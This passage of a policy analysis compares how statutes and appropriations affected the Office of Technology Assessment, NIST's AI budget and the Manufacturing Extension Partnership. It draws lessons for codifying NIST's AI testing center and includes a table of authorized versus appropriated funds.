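### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give members advice on new technologies that was independent of the executive branch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in just over two decades. Representative Henry Hyde told the House that by 1995 it had 190 jobs and an annual budget of $22 million.

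In 1995, a new majority in Congress wanted to shrink the government. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), praised its staff but argued that other agencies did the same work. Critics had also accused the office of being slow and of bias against President Reagan's missile defense plan. Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service, but his plan did not become law. Congress provided only enough money for an orderly closure. OTA shut on 29 September, according to its report *The OTA Legacy*.

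Congress never repealed OTA's statute, which still set out the office's structure, duties and powers when the Congressional Research Service reviewed it in 2020, 25 years after the office closed. Congress could therefore reopen OTA through a spending bill, without a separate law to authorize it, although it would also have to revive the office's oversight board and advisory council. The House tried in 2019 with $6.0 million, about a quarter of the old budget, but the final act provided nothing.

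Meanwhile, Congress paid for similar work without a statute. For fiscal 2002, appropriators used report language to have GAO spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. GAO studied the use of biometrics for border security, with advice from 35 outside experts, and published the result in November 2002. By 2019, it had completed 16 assessments and opened a science and technology office with 49 analysts, and it planned to expand the office to 140. As of 2020, Congress had not given GAO statutory authority to do technology assessments.

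The comparison suggests that money matters more than a statute, but GAO's 16 studies only partly replaced OTA's work, even allowing for the memoranda and workshop proceedings among OTA's 750 documents. GAO's new work also began inside a large agency with its own statute and staff, and the AI center has had the same advantage at NIST.

A codified AI center would probably face less danger than OTA did. OTA depended on its own appropriation and had no other funding when Congress ended it. If Congress codified the center and later stopped mentioning it in the explanatory statement, NIST could still pay for it from its laboratory account and would be legally required to keep it open, though perhaps with only a few people.

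### What Congress authorized for NIST and what it provided

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 authorized $64.0 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2021, with the amount growing by about 10 percent a year through fiscal 2025. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized yearly sums for NIST as a whole that rise to $2.283 billion in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institute of Standards and Technology*. NIST had $1.230 billion in fiscal 2022.

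Earmarks can hide a shortfall against authorized funding. NIST's fiscal 2023 appropriation was $103 million more than the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized, but it included $395 million in earmarks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. Without the earmarks, it was $292 million below the authorized amount.

The table leaves out earmarks and one-time supplemental money so that it compares authorized sums with NIST's regular budget. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash means no confirmed figure or nothing to compare.

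| Fiscal year | AI work: authorized | AI work: appropriated | AI work: shortfall | All of NIST: authorized | All of NIST: appropriated | All of NIST: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64.0 | – | – | Before the 2022 act | 1,034.5 | – |
| 2022 | 70.4 | – | – | Before the 2022 act | About 1,060 | – |
| 2023 | 77.4 | – | – | About 1,551 | About 1,232 | 319 (21%) |
| 2024 | 85.2 | – | – | About 1,650 | 1,157 | 493 (30%) |
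| 2025 | 93.7 | 51.0 | 42.7 (46%) | More than 1,650 | 1,157 | More than 493 (30%) |
| 2026 | Expired | 56.0 | – | More than 1,650 | 1,184 | More than 466 (28%) |

The fiscal 2021 total comes from the Congressional Research Service (2021), and the authorized sum for fiscal 2024 comes from Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024). The totals for fiscal 2025 and 2026 are from Gates and Szakal. For those two years the table gives only a minimum shortfall, because the authorized sums kept rising after fiscal 2024. The AI columns are less comparable than the others because NIST's AI budget may cover some work outside the 2020 act. If so, the real AI shortfall was larger than the table shows.

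Congress probably provided about the same share of the authorized AI money in fiscal 2024 as in fiscal 2025, or slightly more, because the full-year continuing resolution kept most funding levels the same. AI funding then rose after the authorization expired. One increase proves little, but it shows that appropriators did not need a current authorized sum to provide more money.

The 2022 act may have helped NIST's funding for a year. NIST's regular budget rose by 16 percent in fiscal 2023, the first year the act covered, according to AIP's *FY23 Budget Outcomes* (2023). President Biden had requested a 38 percent increase. In fiscal 2024 the regular budget fell by about 6 percent, although the authorized sum rose by about the same percentage. The House bill for fiscal 2027 would provide NIST $1,025.2 million excluding earmarks, 45 percent of what the act authorizes for that year.

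Other science agencies also received less than Congress had authorized. In fiscal 2023, the National Science Foundation, the Energy Department's Office of Science and NIST together got nearly $3 billion less than the level set in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, according to FAS's *FY 2024 CHIPS and Science Appropriations Update* (2023). Biden's request for fiscal 2024 was $5.1 billion below the authorized level, although he had signed the act months earlier.

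Earlier laws also set funding targets for NIST that Congress did not meet. A 2007 act authorized enough money to double NIST's main research accounts in seven years, and a 2010 act extended the schedule to 11 years. The Congressional Research Service found that those accounts grew by 42.3 percent between fiscal 2006 and fiscal 2016. At that pace, doubling them would take about 20 years.

Even so, the 2020 act affected NIST's work by giving it two years to develop an AI risk framework. NIST published the framework within weeks of the deadline, using its ordinary laboratory funding. It might have written something similar without the act, because it had been working on AI standards since at least 2019, when an executive order assigned it some of that work.

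### A program with a statute, an appropriation and a hostile secretary

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership has much stronger legal protection than the AI center. Congress created it by statute in 1988, reauthorized it in 2022 and reserves money for it in the text of the yearly appropriations act. The program supports 51 local centers, one in each state and one in Puerto Rico, that help small manufacturers improve their equipment and methods. Nonprofits, universities and state agencies run the centers. Federal money has historically covered half of the centers' costs, according to Graham and Hujber, who write for the nonprofit SSTI.

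On 1 April 2025, NIST told ten of the local centers that it would not renew their funding. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Science Committee Members Blast Trump Administration for its Attack on American Manufacturing* (2025) lists the ten states, which include Kansas, Maine, Mississippi and Nevada. About $13 million was at stake (Ballard, 2025, *Department of Commerce reverses decision to withhold funds appropriated by Congress*). NIST told the centers that it was shifting money and staff to emerging technologies such as AI. It could not lawfully spend money reserved for the partnership on AI, but it could refuse to renew a center's agreement.

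NIST reversed the decision within about two weeks and renewed the ten centers' funding through the end of the fiscal year. By then, local programs were urging the manufacturers they served to contact their members of Congress, according to IndustryWeek's *Manufacturing Extension Partnerships Regain Funding, for Now*.

A December letter from 28 senators in the Democratic caucus describes further delays in detail, though it relies heavily on the local centers' trade association (Office of Senator Peters, 2025). Eleven centers were due to start a new funding year on 1 July. NIST told them they could spend only one-twelfth of their awards until they signed new terms, which included winding down their programs the following year. Several returned signed agreements, but the senators wrote that NIST had not approved any of them by December.

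On 10 October 2025, during the government shutdown, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, wrote that the agency would end the Manufacturing Extension Partnership because it was "not consistent with the Secretary's priorities." IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress’ Allocation* reported that NIST defended the decision by citing the President's budget request, which contained no money for the partnership. The article incorrectly said that Congress had already allocated the fiscal 2026 money, when only the appropriations committees had approved it.

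Congress enacted the $175 million in January 2026. The act also prohibited NIST from reducing the number of active local centers, according to *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). IndustryWeek's *8 States Return to Manufacturing Partnership Map* found that by April, Alaska and California no longer had centers and NIST had suspended Ohio's pending an audit, although the delays may not explain every gap. *13 Manufacturing Extension Partnerships in Funding Limbo* (Putre, 2026) reported that 13 centers were waiting for late renewals in July. On 15 September, almost eight months after the act became law, NIST (2026) announced more than $30 million for centers in 11 states and Puerto Rico.

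The Commerce Department has blamed the program's own problems, citing its inspector general's findings on executive pay and exaggerated claims of economic impact. In a June letter published by the Office of Senator Peters (2026), Senators Cantwell and Peters replied that the inspector general had told Democratic staff that these findings did not justify ending the funding. They asked GAO to examine whether the department had broken the law.

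According to the trade association, about 90 percent of the local centers had frozen hiring or laid off staff by October 2025. The association has an interest in overstating the damage, but a nonprofit that expects half its income from the government would struggle to keep its full staff through months of uncertainty. Congress had set the amount and purpose of the money, but the department still controlled when it was released.

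Some senators want to close that gap with another statute, the Defend American Manufacturing Act. It would stop the department from suspending a center's funding unless the center had received a poor evaluation, and would set deadlines for replacing operators. Its sponsors evidently think the existing law leaves the department too much discretion, even when Congress provides the full appropriation.

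The AI center is less exposed to this kind of delay because most of its testers are federal employees, whom NIST pays directly and whose jobs do not depend on a yearly agreement. An unsympathetic secretary could still postpone hiring, computing contracts and equipment purchases, and the 1988 statute suggests that writing the center into law would not be enough to prevent this.

### Why the program without a statute did better with the administration

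In its fiscal 2027 request, the administration proposed eliminating the partnership, which has a statute, and its 89 positions, while more than doubling the budget of the AI center, which has no statute. House appropriators restored all of the partnership's money but offered the AI center only part of the proposed increase.

The AI center had no statute to protect it, but the administration liked AI, and Lutnick had redesigned the office to suit his priorities. He told senators in June 2025 that he considered the partnership "outdated." A secretary with the opposite priorities might have cut the AI center first, and with less legal difficulty.

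The partnership's organized beneficiaries are at least as good an explanation as its statute for why the House protected it. The partnership has clients in every state and a trade association that can quickly collect complaints. NIST's April 2025 list included Maine and Kansas, the home states of Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Jerry Moran, who leads its CJS subcommittee. Ohio's two senators, both Republicans, helped lead the Defend American Manufacturing Act after NIST suspended their state's center. They might have defended local manufacturers just as strongly if the program had existed only in appropriations acts.

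OTA's history also fits this explanation. Its clients were members and committees of Congress, and few voters would have noticed when it closed. The AI center also lacks local offices. Its most obvious supporters are a handful of AI companies and some security agencies. They have influence in Washington, but they cannot get factory owners in every district to complain, and codifying the center would not change that.

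Strong support for the partnership has done much more to prevent cuts than to increase its budget. It received $158.0 million in fiscal 2022, and Biden requested $275.3 million for fiscal 2023 (Sargent, 2022, *The National Institute of Standards and Technology*). Congress provided $175.0 million in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, and the House has proposed the same amount again.

Popular programs tend to gain both statutes and money, so a simple comparison of offices with and without statutes would overstate how much a statute helps an office get money. Popularity may explain some of the increase in NIST's budget in fiscal 2023, because the enthusiasm that helped pass the CHIPS and Science Act probably also helped NIST with appropriators.

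The cases here partly avoid that problem because the offices had a statute without money or money without a statute, but they are also unusual. OTA lost its funding after a change of party control, and the partnership faced a secretary who wanted to end it. An ordinary codified office might have an easier time. A better comparison would follow many small federal programs of similar size and popularity for several years before and after Congress codified some of them.

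### What a statute changed without new money

The risk framework is the best example of a statute changing an agency's work without a matching increase in its budget. The 2020 act required NIST to produce the framework, and its staff did. If Congress codified the AI center with a firm duty to test frontier models, NIST would similarly have to put that testing ahead of optional work, such as writing guidelines or helping other agencies.

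The statute also gave the partnership's defenders a stronger argument, because they could accuse NIST of defying the law and ask GAO to investigate on that basis. When the White House told the AI center to stop publishing, Senator Budd had no comparable law to cite. But this did not reliably produce money on time. Local centers were still waiting for renewals 15 months after NIST sent its first letters.

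OTA's statute preserved the legal basis for reopening the office, but the office's expertise was lost. If Congress funded OTA again, its new director would still have to recruit analysts, find outside experts and rebuild working relations with committees. If NIST stopped paying the AI center's staff, the center would similarly lose a team that knows how to attack frontier models and has the trust of the companies that build them, even if a statute authorized the center.

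None of these statutes supplied staff or equipment by itself. The cases are much weaker evidence about the special hiring powers and confidentiality rules in H.R. 9363, because provisions like those played little part in what happened. NIST could give Congress more direct evidence of how useful the hiring powers are by comparing how long its existing special-expert jobs and similar ordinary jobs stay vacant.
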